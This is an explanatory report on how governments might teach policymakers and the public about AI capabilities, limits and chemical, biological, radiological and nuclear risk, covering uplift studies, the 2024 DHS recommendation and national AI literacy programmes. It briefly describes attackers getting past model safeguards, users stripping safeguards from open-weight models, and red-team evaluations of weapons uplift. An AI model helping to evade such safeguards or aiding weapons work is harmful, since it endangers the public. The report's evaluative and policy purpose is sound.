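# Government education of policymakers and the public on AI capabilities, limits and CBRN risks

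## What a non-specialist needs to know before judging AI and CBRN risk

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to weapons of those four kinds, the materials that go into them and the risks they pose. AI systems that can explain science and plan complicated tasks might also help someone build such a weapon. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security recommended that a federal body teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI can do and what risks it carries. Few policymakers (elected officials, their staff and the civil servants who help decide policy) have training in AI or biology. They need some AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge and skill to use AI sensibly and judge claims about it, and a rough idea of how hard these weapons are to make.

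### The technology

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions or carry out tasks in words or code. Chatbots that draft letters or explain bills run on these models. A model's answers can be detailed and correct, but false answers can sound just as confident.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions with little human oversight. If someone asks about a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot suggests hotels, while an agent compares prices, books the room and puts the dates in the calendar. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes agents that operate biological software and laboratory equipment.

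A biological design tool is an AI model that learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or proposes new sequences. It works a little like predictive text on a phone, but with the building blocks of proteins instead of words. A detergent maker might use one to look for an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. Many proposals fail in the laboratory, so someone still has to test them.

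Language models and design tools pose different risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 specialists. Several participants thought that language models lower the barrier for people who know little, while others were more concerned that design tools expand what experts can attempt.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that, given ten attempts, sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time. Design tools have far fewer safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

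The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run or alter it. Once the parameters are published, the developer cannot recall them or refuse anyone access, as it could with a closed model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so freely available models will probably match today's closed models fairly soon.

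### What stands in an attacker's way

"CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though people tend to speak of them as one threat. An attacker may lack materials, equipment, skill or knowledge, and which shortage matters most depends on the kind of weapon.

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and the material they require is scarce. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which draws on workshops with nuclear security specialists, names access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. The Forum is an association of AI companies and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is hard to dispute for a small group with no material. A state that can produce the material may instead lack skilled staff, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025)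 argues that language models may soon stand in for some of them. Outsiders find this difficult to check. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2025), noted that the AI community had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because the work seems to require classified information.

Radiological weapons harm people through radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. They are easier to engineer than a nuclear bomb, but the main obstacle is again getting the radioactive material, because governments license and guard it.

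Chemical weapons are toxic substances used to injure or kill. The difficulty of making them is more evenly divided among getting controlled ingredients, getting suitable equipment, and having the skill to handle something that could easily kill its maker.

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms, or toxins, that someone releases deliberately. Making them takes considerable skill. Most attempts by groups outside government have failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising a pathogen is so complicated, according to a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. That may be changing. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation among the developments lowering the barriers.

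Evidence about one kind of weapon is of little use for judging the others, because the obstacles differ. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) criticizes safety work for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. It argues that tests built around that scenario are a poor guide to chemical attacks, which involve different technical steps.

### From intention to harm

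To carry out an attack, someone has to form the intention, settle on a plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon, and use it, all without being caught. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, said in Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that physically creating these weapons remains hard and that many steps separate an idea from its execution.

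Information helps an attacker more at some stages than at others. It does little to create a motive, though it can turn a vague wish into a plan. During acquisition, an attacker can use it to learn what they lack, but they still have to obtain any controlled material, and a supplier who checks customers can refuse to sell. Good advice could help most during production, because beginners make mistakes there and cannot tell what went wrong. Information can also help with planning the weapon's use, but the attacker still has to carry out the plan physically.

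A hypothetical example shows why the weakest link matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of acquisition, production and use, and the stages do not affect one another. The chance of getting through all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If AI raises the chance of success at production to 90%, the total rises to 22.5%. If the chance of acquisition is only 1%, the same help with production raises the total from 0.25% to 0.45%. A headline could accurately report that the risk almost doubled in either case, but the absolute increase is 10 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

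An attacker's prior expertise also matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats it as what determines how much help the attacker needs from AI. A specialist may need only a little, while a beginner may need a great deal. Experts still disagree about whether specialists or beginners gain more from AI.

### Uplift, and how researchers measure it

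Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as a search engine. As a harmless example, suppose 50 people try to repair a dishwasher with a search engine and 30 succeed. Another 50 have a chatbot as well, and 31 succeed. The chatbot may have answered every question correctly, but the search engine led to the same answers, so the uplift is only two percentage points, which could easily be luck. If 45 of the chatbot group had succeeded, the uplift would have been 30 points.

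The uplift figure depends on the comparison group. If only 5 of 50 people could repair the machine with no help, the first chatbot group would show an uplift of 52 points over them. So a policymaker who hears that a model gives "significant uplift", or none, should ask what the researchers compared it with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations do not share a definition of uplift. RAND, a research institute, has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI safety institute has used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

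Even an honest comparison gets harder to make over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that search engines now contain AI, so a group that is supposed to work without AI may be using some. Other evaluators compare a new model with open-weight ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judged that the Beam model added nothing material to biological-weapons capability beyond what open-weight models already offer. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it doesn't measure how much help the open-weight models themselves give. Each model in a long run of releases could pass the test while the help available to everyone kept growing.

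Much of the evidence that reaches the public comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. Scores have risen fast. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the scores measure the model's answers, and the risk depends on what a person then manages to do. The Beam report states that higher accuracy on its own multiple-choice chemistry benchmark does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons.

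A randomised controlled trial can get closer. Researchers randomly choose which participants get access to AI, then compare the groups' results. The groups should be alike in other respects, so AI is the likely cause of any difference too large to be luck. If people chose for themselves, those who used AI might be keener or better trained. Researchers have begun to run such trials in working laboratories, usually with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The results still directly apply only to the participants, tasks and model tested, and they quickly become outdated. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

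Laboratory trials matter because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A beginner who lacks it can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a dense loaf. The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into a weak form, which people could write down but haven't, a somatic form, which consists of physical skills, and a communal form, which people absorb by working among others who have it. A chatbot can plausibly supply some of the weak form, and a model that watches through a camera might supply more. How much more is an open question that a written test cannot settle.

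*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can give good answers without giving its users much uplift. Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some planned a fictional attack on paper with a search engine, others planned one with an unreleased model, and one group planned without the model and then revised with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans made from scratch and in revised ones.

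The model's instruction passed the study's bar for expert level in all four areas, though the share of expert-level ratings ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological area. The developers then added protections, and a retest found the model below the thresholds. Nothing was tested in practice, so the grades are specialists' guesses about what would work, and the result applies to one model at one time. In the same month, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gave a more worrying assessment of biology, saying that language models could now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give such guidance and still fail to beat a search engine by a set margin, but reading only one of them would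 give a lopsided picture.

### Who has to decide what

Legislators and their staff decide, for instance, whether to require tests of AI models or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and how much money to give the agencies involved. They often have to choose before the evidence is complete, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Staff members need enough background to question a lobbyist or a worried scientist, since the legislator will probably rely on the staff's summary.

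Civil servants turn broad aims into rules, guidance and contracts. They have to decide which tests to accept as evidence, so they need the technical detail about baselines and thresholds more than anyone else on this list except the scientists who run the tests.

Scientists decide what to study, what to publish and whether to release a tool openly. The difficult idea for them is the information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. A biologist may know a lot about pathogens but little about AI, while the opposite may be true of an AI researcher, so each may need teaching in the other's subject.

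Members of the public decide whom to believe, which policies and candidates to support, and what to do if officials issue a warning. They can make those decisions well without knowing how any weapon works, as long as they understand that a chatbot's fluent answer is far from a finished weapon and that this gap may narrow.

### What counts as an accurate view

An accurate view matches the evidence, including how uncertain the evidence is. The Federation of American Scientists' report warns policymakers against assuming either that impressive output means real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last. People who are certain that chatbots are harmless, or that they have made mass murder easy, have an inaccurate view. Stated probabilities can be held to a stricter standard, calibration, which is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated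 person calls many things 70% likely, about seven in ten of them happen.

How concerned people are after a course or briefing is a poor measure of its success, because people can become more worried without becoming better informed. Suppose two people leave the same briefing more worried than when they arrived. One had believed that chatbots know nothing useful about biology, and is now better informed. The other already believed that any teenager with a chatbot could start a pandemic, and has moved further from the evidence. A survey that measured only concern would count both as successes. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy on unconventional weapons, and a programme that aimed only to raise concern could easily add to that problem.

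*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether writing personalised stories with an AI makes distant policy risks feel close. It randomly assigned participants to that exercise, a text by an expert or an interactive placebo, and its registered hypotheses concerned felt closeness, attitudes and familiarity with the subject. Those measures suit a study of psychological distance, but they don't show whether participants' estimates of the risk became more realistic.

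Satisfaction is also a poor measure of learning, because people enjoy a good speaker whether or not the speaker is right. Organisers who treat support for a policy, such as votes for a bill, as evidence of learning are measuring persuasion. Two legislators can agree on every fact about AI and biology and still vote differently because one cares more about the burden on research or trusts the regulator less.

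To find out whether people have learned, organisers have to ask them questions with defensible answers before and after the session, and compare their results with those of similar people who did not attend. Some questions should test for complacency and others for alarm. For example, organisers could ask whether a high benchmark score proves that beginners could build a weapon, and whether a failed trial with an old model shows that a new one is safe. The answer to both is no, but someone who has only become more worried will tend to get the first one wrong.

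## The 2024 Homeland Security recommendation and what followed

The recommendation that a federal body teach people about AI goes back to an October 2023 executive order, in which President Biden called for a report on which AI models might pose CBRN risks, with advice on how to use such models. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote the report. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, DHS (2024) called the office its "single point of CBRN expertise". Congress had established the office in a 2018 law, and it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*.

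The office consulted specialists in AI and in CBRN threats, the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators of models. Its report was 24 pages long, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The office finished the report in late April 2024, but a DHS news release on 29 April referred readers to a fact sheet instead. The full text, which recommended educating the public, came out about two months later, on Friday 21 June according to MeriTalk and on the following Monday according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

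Press accounts of the 2024 Homeland Security recommendation differ a good deal in tone. Bloomberg Government led with catastrophic weapons and quoted a warning about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Axios reported the same concern, but added that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced made-up information. It also listed defensive uses, such as tracing an attack to its source and checking whether countries comply with weapons treaties. A legislator's aide who read only the Bloomberg Government account would have learned about the danger but not the models' limits.

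### The education recommendation

MeriTalk paraphrased the proposal in one sentence, saying that the government should designate a federal entity to develop programmes on AI's capabilities and risks for policymakers, scientists and the public. No outlet named the entity or reported what it would teach, what the programmes would cost, how many people they should reach or how anyone would measure whether they had worked. The three groups would need very different courses, and the coverage doesn't mention how one entity would serve them all.

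The recommendation's wording also omits AI's limits. It covers capabilities and risks, so an instructor could follow it exactly without explaining why a good chatbot answer is not nearly enough to make a weapon. A sensible instructor would explain the limits anyway, but a contractor working to a written specification might not.

Several of the office's other proposals were more concrete. It wanted federal agencies to include AI in the CBRN threat information they regularly share with one another and with state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Officials would then learn about AI risks through channels they already use. A county emergency manager, for example, might read about a new AI-related risk in the same bulletin that covers other threats, without having to attend a course.

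The office also proposed training for people who test AI models, including red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the training would cover specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, and trainees would first have to pass background checks or obtain security clearances. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge of the office, had seen a need for such help among AI companies. "They all want to do a good job," she told FedScoop, but they were unsure how. In February 2026, Hersman and Nelson wrote that companies still lacked the classified intelligence to understand who might attack, while governments lacked both the companies' data on suspicious users and a full understanding of AI.

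A third proposal, for common guidance among agencies on what to classify where AI and CBRN overlap, would matter a great deal to anyone writing a course. Suppose government testers find that a new model helps beginners past one difficult step in making a chemical weapon. Evaluators with clearances could learn which step, and legislators might hear more in a closed briefing than the public could. A public course could perhaps report that the model gave real help at one stage, but its audience would have to trust that claim without seeing the evidence. If two agencies classified different parts of the finding, an instructor would not know how much of even that claim was safe to repeat.

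The office also proposed criteria for keeping sensitive data out of public databases on which AI could train. Such data includes genetic sequences linked to toxicity, which a public course would not need.

The recommendations were not binding. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* quoted a DHS spokesperson saying the office would "explore how to operationalize" them through existing coordination groups. The office would also bring AI into its own threat assessments, planning and purchasing. Those are reasonable next steps for such an office, but they would not have educated legislators or the public. The office had also described AI work as scattered across agencies with no overarching legal framework. That made choosing the "designated" entity the hardest part of the recommendation, and the office did not name one.

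### Why chemical and biological threats came first

The president had asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan told Nover this was because AI was already further along in chemistry and biology than in the other fields, and some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. Callahan also cited a separate classified report being written by the Department of Energy, which specialises in nuclear and radiological threats.

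The order of priority therefore came from timing and a division of labour between departments. Callahan described every threat of this kind as "low probability, but high impact" and did not rank them by severity. A course based only on the public report could easily mislead people. It would cover pathogens and toxic chemicals at length but say little about nuclear weapons, so people might conclude that the government had examined the nuclear risk and found it small, when its assessment was in a document they could not read.

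Callahan also told Nover that studying AI more closely had left her "more sanguine". She said that AI was at an early stage, so the government could still act in time, and that developers were cooperating. The physical obstacles to making a weapon also remained, and the office hoped to add others, a strategy she called "pathway defeat".

This is one official's experience in 2024, too little to show that learning about the subject calms people down, and the first of those reasons is now weaker. In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that the newest models had kept improving at high-level biological research (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*). That month *Science* published work in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Experts told the Post that physical obstacles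 remained, with the gap between the digital world and the biological one still a major hurdle, though automated laboratories could narrow it.

### How the office closed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. DHS had already delivered its report, so the revocation did not undo it, but the recommendations were only advisory and no longer had an order behind them.

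The office was in a weak position as well. Its authorisation came up for renewal in 2023, and Talking Points Memo reported that Senator Rand Paul had used parliamentary manoeuvres to delay it. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was then close to shutting the office. Callahan, who had left the government, defended it in an article in The Hill, *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, which opens with an imagined swarm of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium. The article is far more alarmed than Callahan's "more sanguine" remark in the interview. Someone can think AI manageable and still fear a chemical attack, but Callahan was explaining a risk in the interview and trying to save an office in the article. Audiences would benefit from asking which of these an expert on this subject is doing.

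Congress agreed to the administration's proposal to dismantle the office. Legis1, which covers legislation, called this the one major concession the administration won in the department's 2026 spending bill, while lawmakers blocked nine of its other significant proposals. The bill gives effect to an explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, which divides the office's functions among seven parts of the department, including Customs and Border Protection, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. The statement directs the secretary to appoint one senior civil servant to coordinate work on CBRN threats and explosives, and to explain to Congress within 90 days how the department will keep the quality of that work from declining.

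The transfers total about $375 million, including $19.6 million to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for training, exercises and readiness. No line in the list mentions AI or public education. The statement does require DHS to brief Congress on the department's own AI strategy and its new uses of AI.

By May 2026 the CWMD office no longer existed. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought it sensible to move the training to FEMA, which already runs much of the department's training. Coyle was more worried about losing an assistant secretary, and expected a coordinator to have much less influence. For the education recommendation, this means that FEMA could plausibly run courses for state and local officials, but the person best placed to argue for them inside the department now holds a lower rank.

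### The thinning of expertise at the White House

A teaching programme also needs people who know the subject and can keep its content current. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on the science. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The people covering it included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little background in the subject.

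The Post's account relies on anonymous former officials, some of whom may have resented the cuts. But a White House official did not address the questions about staffing and instead defended the administration's policy, calling its commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing". Other signs support the former officials' account. The administration removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office and revived it only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. Trump had also asked for a revised policy on screening buyers of synthetic genetic material by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year after that deadline.

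By August 2026 the rebuilding had begun, and the White House was reportedly starting an initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had given a series of briefings on biological risk to the White House and half a dozen agencies, and in July 2025 it had hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters. This was more or less the education of policymakers that DHS had recommended, but it came from a company with a commercial stake in how officials see its models. OpenAI knows those models better than any agency does, and a government with few specialists of its own may struggle to notice what a briefing leaves out. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called in September for the White House to restore its own capacity and update its national strategies before the next crisis.

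A policy on high-risk biological research, which the administration released in July 2026, gives the White House a more formal role. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the policy ends federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways, but generally leaves purely computational work alone. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group could supply up-to-date material for a course, but Nextgov mentions no duty to explain these developments to anyone outside government.

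### Who has the duty now

By early December 2026 no federal body had publicly taken on the job that DHS described. Agencies may hold briefings that they don't announce, but a programme for the public could hardly be secret. The Post noted that no single agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, which includes laboratory safety, public health and diplomacy. Several agencies, each with a different job, would be candidates to run a course on AI and CBRN risks.

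The White House AI Education Task Force, the most promising by name, focuses on schools. The White House (2025) described the subject of its third meeting, in December 2025, as the opportunities and challenges of AI in K-12 education (kindergarten through high school).

Trump announced a much more powerful body in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it will coordinate the government's "engagement" with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and companies. In its account of the first meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House said the purpose of talking to outside groups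 is "to inform and implement its efforts". By that description, the task force would be learning from the public and the companies rather than educating them.

The task force has three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with biosecurity as one of its main subjects, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A clear public version would be useful to anyone planning a course, but the reported plans don't include one. The task force is to submit its own findings only to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. It could assign the education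 duty to an agency in that time, but it could not carry out the duty itself, because people would need new teaching with each new generation of models.

The Justice Department set up a similarly named unit in November to keep foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). DHS itself may have come closest to following the recommendation in 2026, when a DHS-funded research centre gave a demonstration of AI misuse.

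The Commerce Department has a strong claim to this role on technical grounds, because it houses the government's centre for AI safety and standards. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. People who suspected that the centre cleared its lessons with the White House would have less reason to believe them, whether reassuring or alarming. A bill in Congress would have the department run a public campaign on AI, but until such a bill becomes law, the department has no duty to teach anyone.

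## National AI courses and campaigns for the public

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (S. 1699) would have the Commerce Department run a public campaign on AI. Senators Young, Schatz, Rounds and Kelly introduced it in May 2025, and it has not become law. Three other efforts to improve AI literacy have got further. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor published a framework for anyone who trains workers to use AI. In September 2026 Canada launched a National AI Literacy Initiative, with free courses from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, one of the country's three national AI institutes. Under Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that supply or use AI systems must support their staff's AI literacy, though legislators softened that duty in July 2026.

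Comparing the four programmes shows what governments choose to teach large numbers of people about AI, what they spend on it and how they decide whether it has worked. None of the programmes is about CBRN threats.

| Effort | Audience | Aim | Money | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative | Students, schoolteachers, the public | Confident and responsible use | C$13 million | Number of people reached |
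| US Labor Department framework | Workers and the people who train them | Skills for work | No budget of its own | Up to each training provider |
| S. 1699 (proposed) | The US public | Informed consumers | No new money | Reach, engagement, adoption of best practices, satisfaction |
| Article 4 of the EU AI Act | Staff who operate AI systems | Informed use at work | Organisations bear the cost | No required level of literacy |

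### Aims and audiences

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes one course for students, one for schoolteachers and one for everyone else. The courses are meant to help people understand AI, use it and, if they wish, build with it. The larger purpose is to increase the use of AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on AI use in the country, on the grounds that people will not use AI until they trust it. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%.

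That purpose could conflict with accuracy. Suppose a student who copies a chatbot's answers into essays learns how often such answers are false, and so trusts chatbots less. The lesson has worked, but a government that measured trust would record a failure. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, seems aware of the problem. In a *Q&A* with BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, he declined to blame public concern about AI on ignorance and said that Amii wanted people to come to the debate informed.

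The US Labor Department's aims are also economic. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* defines AI literacy as the basic skills that let people use and evaluate AI responsibly, with a focus on the generative tools common in workplaces. It suggests that workers begin with routine tasks such as drafting emails, and compare the AI's version with their own. Mack and Stockton (2026) described the framework as voluntary guidance in the accompanying notice, *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, which they addressed to state workforce agencies, community colleges and job centres, among others.

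S. 1699, a U.S. Senate bill, comes closer to what DHS recommended because it aims to help people judge AI well, whether or not they use more of it. It defines "AI consumer literacy" as understanding the capabilities and limitations of different kinds of AI and being able to use information about AI products to make responsible decisions. This is still a narrow scope, since a campaign built on that definition would prepare someone to question a company selling an AI financial adviser, but not a news story about AI and pathogens.

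Article 4 has the narrowest audience. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended Act, includes "affected persons" in the definition of AI literacy, meaning people on whom an organisation's AI is used, but the duty covers only staff and others who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf. A bank would have to support the AI literacy of an employee who uses AI to assess loans, but not that of a customer whose loan the AI helps to refuse. The duty does not cover people who use a chatbot at home either. It does cover many civil servants, because public authorities count as organisations that use AI, but it treats them as users of AI rather than as policymakers.

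### Limits, misuse and weapons

The Labor Department's framework is the most explicit about AI's limits. It includes a unit on AI's "confident but incorrect" answers and lists ways to catch them, such as comparing an answer with trusted sources and looking for missing steps. According to Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here*, the Canadian student course will also cover AI's limitations. It has a section on evaluating answers and another on writing prompts, and it assumes little or no technical knowledge. S. 1699 would have the Commerce Department explain what AI consumer products can and cannot do. Article 4 leaves the content to each organisation, and the Act's definition of AI literacy refers to risks and possible harm without giving examples.

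Each text's discussion of misuse focuses on the harms its audience is likely to face. The Labor Department's framework mentions plagiarism, impersonation and "harm", and recommends that workers know how to report problems. S. 1699 covers deepfakes in some detail and calls for special outreach to groups vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, including older people. The Canadian launch release mentions bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

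The Labor Department's framework, S. 1699, and Article 4 and its definition do not mention biological or chemical risk. The public descriptions of the Canadian courses do not refer to weapons, though individual lessons may cover them. Amii (2026) also offers colleges extra material for particular subjects, including chemistry. A lesson on misuse would fit well there, since chemistry students have to learn about hazardous substances anyway.

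These priorities are sensible for most people. A pensioner is far more likely to get a call from a cloned voice asking for money than to encounter a chemical weapon, and a short course can't cover everything. But someone who has learned only that chatbots make things up might conclude that a chatbot could never help an attacker. That would be complacent, given that the unreleased model in the Amazon study reached expert level on some dangerous subjects. Courses should also teach that models are often right, even about difficult technical matters.

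The Labor Department's preference for hands-on practice has a related weakness, because practice with tasks like writing emails could make people overconfident about their ability to recognise bad advice in fields they don't know. Workers can see straight away whether an AI's email is better than their own, but they can't judge a laboratory procedure by reading it, since it may look fine and still fail for reasons that only an experienced scientist would spot.

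### Money and measures of success

The Government of Canada (2026) put the cost of its partnership with Amii at C$13 million. The initiative aims to reach up to one million students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. If it meets both targets, it will cost about C$12 a learner, not counting anyone who takes the public course. That could pay for a good online course, but hardly for a teacher to answer questions. The national strategy had earlier promised to train just over 3,000 teachers and provide learning kits for their classrooms. Amii now aims to reach 50,000 by 2031, and the larger figure probably reflects lighter training, based on online chapters that any teacher can open.

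The public course is shorter than the three-hour student version. Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*, reported that it would take about 90 minutes and quoted Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promising that it would be available to "every single Canadian" in December. Amii planned a more gradual release, in which community organisations would start offering the course on 4 December and their feedback would shape a later version that anyone could take free online.

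Neither American effort has its own funding. In August 2025 the Labor Department had encouraged states and training bodies to spend existing workforce funds on AI skills, so the framework may influence how they use that money. S. 1699 would require the Commerce Department to advertise on television and radio, publish in several languages, build a website and report to Congress every year, but it would authorise no additional funds. The department would have to take the money from other work, so a small campaign is more likely than a large one.

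In Europe, the July 2026 amendment reduced what organisations have to achieve. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed dropping the duty on organisations altogether, but the European Parliament refused. The final text requires organisations to "support" literacy without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, advised clients that in practice this means documenting their training and awareness programmes, and that they don't need to certify anyone's competence. A company could therefore comply with Article 4 even if its course was poor, as long as it kept good records. Organisations that use high-risk systems still face stricter training requirements.

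The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the board that advises it must recommend common objectives. Both could improve the courses, depending on the kind of training the examples encourage. The EU already runs a repository of literacy practices, compiled from two surveys according to data.europa.eu. Companies can borrow ideas from it, but an organisation's report of a practice doesn't show that anyone learned from it.

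Canada has clear targets for how many people take its AI courses, but not for what they learn. When BetaKit asked what would make the average Canadian AI literate, Linke replied, "I'm not sure I have a specific metric," and said that Amii was trying to give people agency. Agency is a reasonable aim, but nobody could tell whether a course had increased it without first defining it.

S. 1699 is more demanding on paper because it would require the Commerce Department to collect baseline data, measure the campaign's results against them and report the figures to two congressional committees. But none of the four indicators the department must use (reach, engagement, adoption of best practices and satisfaction) measures what people know. Adoption of best practices comes closest, but a family could follow good practice by agreeing on a password to defeat voice-cloning scams and still believe that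 most phone calls are now fake. The bill's list is a minimum, so the department could add a test of knowledge without a change to the text.

### An accurate unit in December 2026

A unit on what AI can and cannot do should now start with its strengths. The best models can prove important new results in mathematics. Working as agents, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who last tried a chatbot two years ago may not know this, and a lesson that opened with chatbot mistakes would confirm their outdated impression.

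The unit should then explain why progress in those fields does not carry over evenly to others. In mathematics and software, a computer can often check the result, so a model can make many attempts and discard the ones that fail. Nobody can check career or marriage advice this way. Laboratory work falls in between, because an experiment eventually shows whether a procedure works, but each attempt takes time, materials and skill. A model's high score in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence of how useful it would be to a beginner in a laboratory.

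The best current illustration of AI's limits is how often models guess at questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of such questions. The firm's late October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

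The "hallucination rate" reported by Artificial Analysis covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It gives false answers to 236 of the other 400 and declines to answer 164, so it answers just under 24% of all the questions falsely. A model with a rate of 4% might get only 300 right but give just 28 false answers, so someone who can't check the answers might be safer with it. (The two rates are real, but the question counts are invented.) A good unit would work through an example like this, because a newspaper could easily misreport a rate of 59% as meaning that AI is wrong most of the time.

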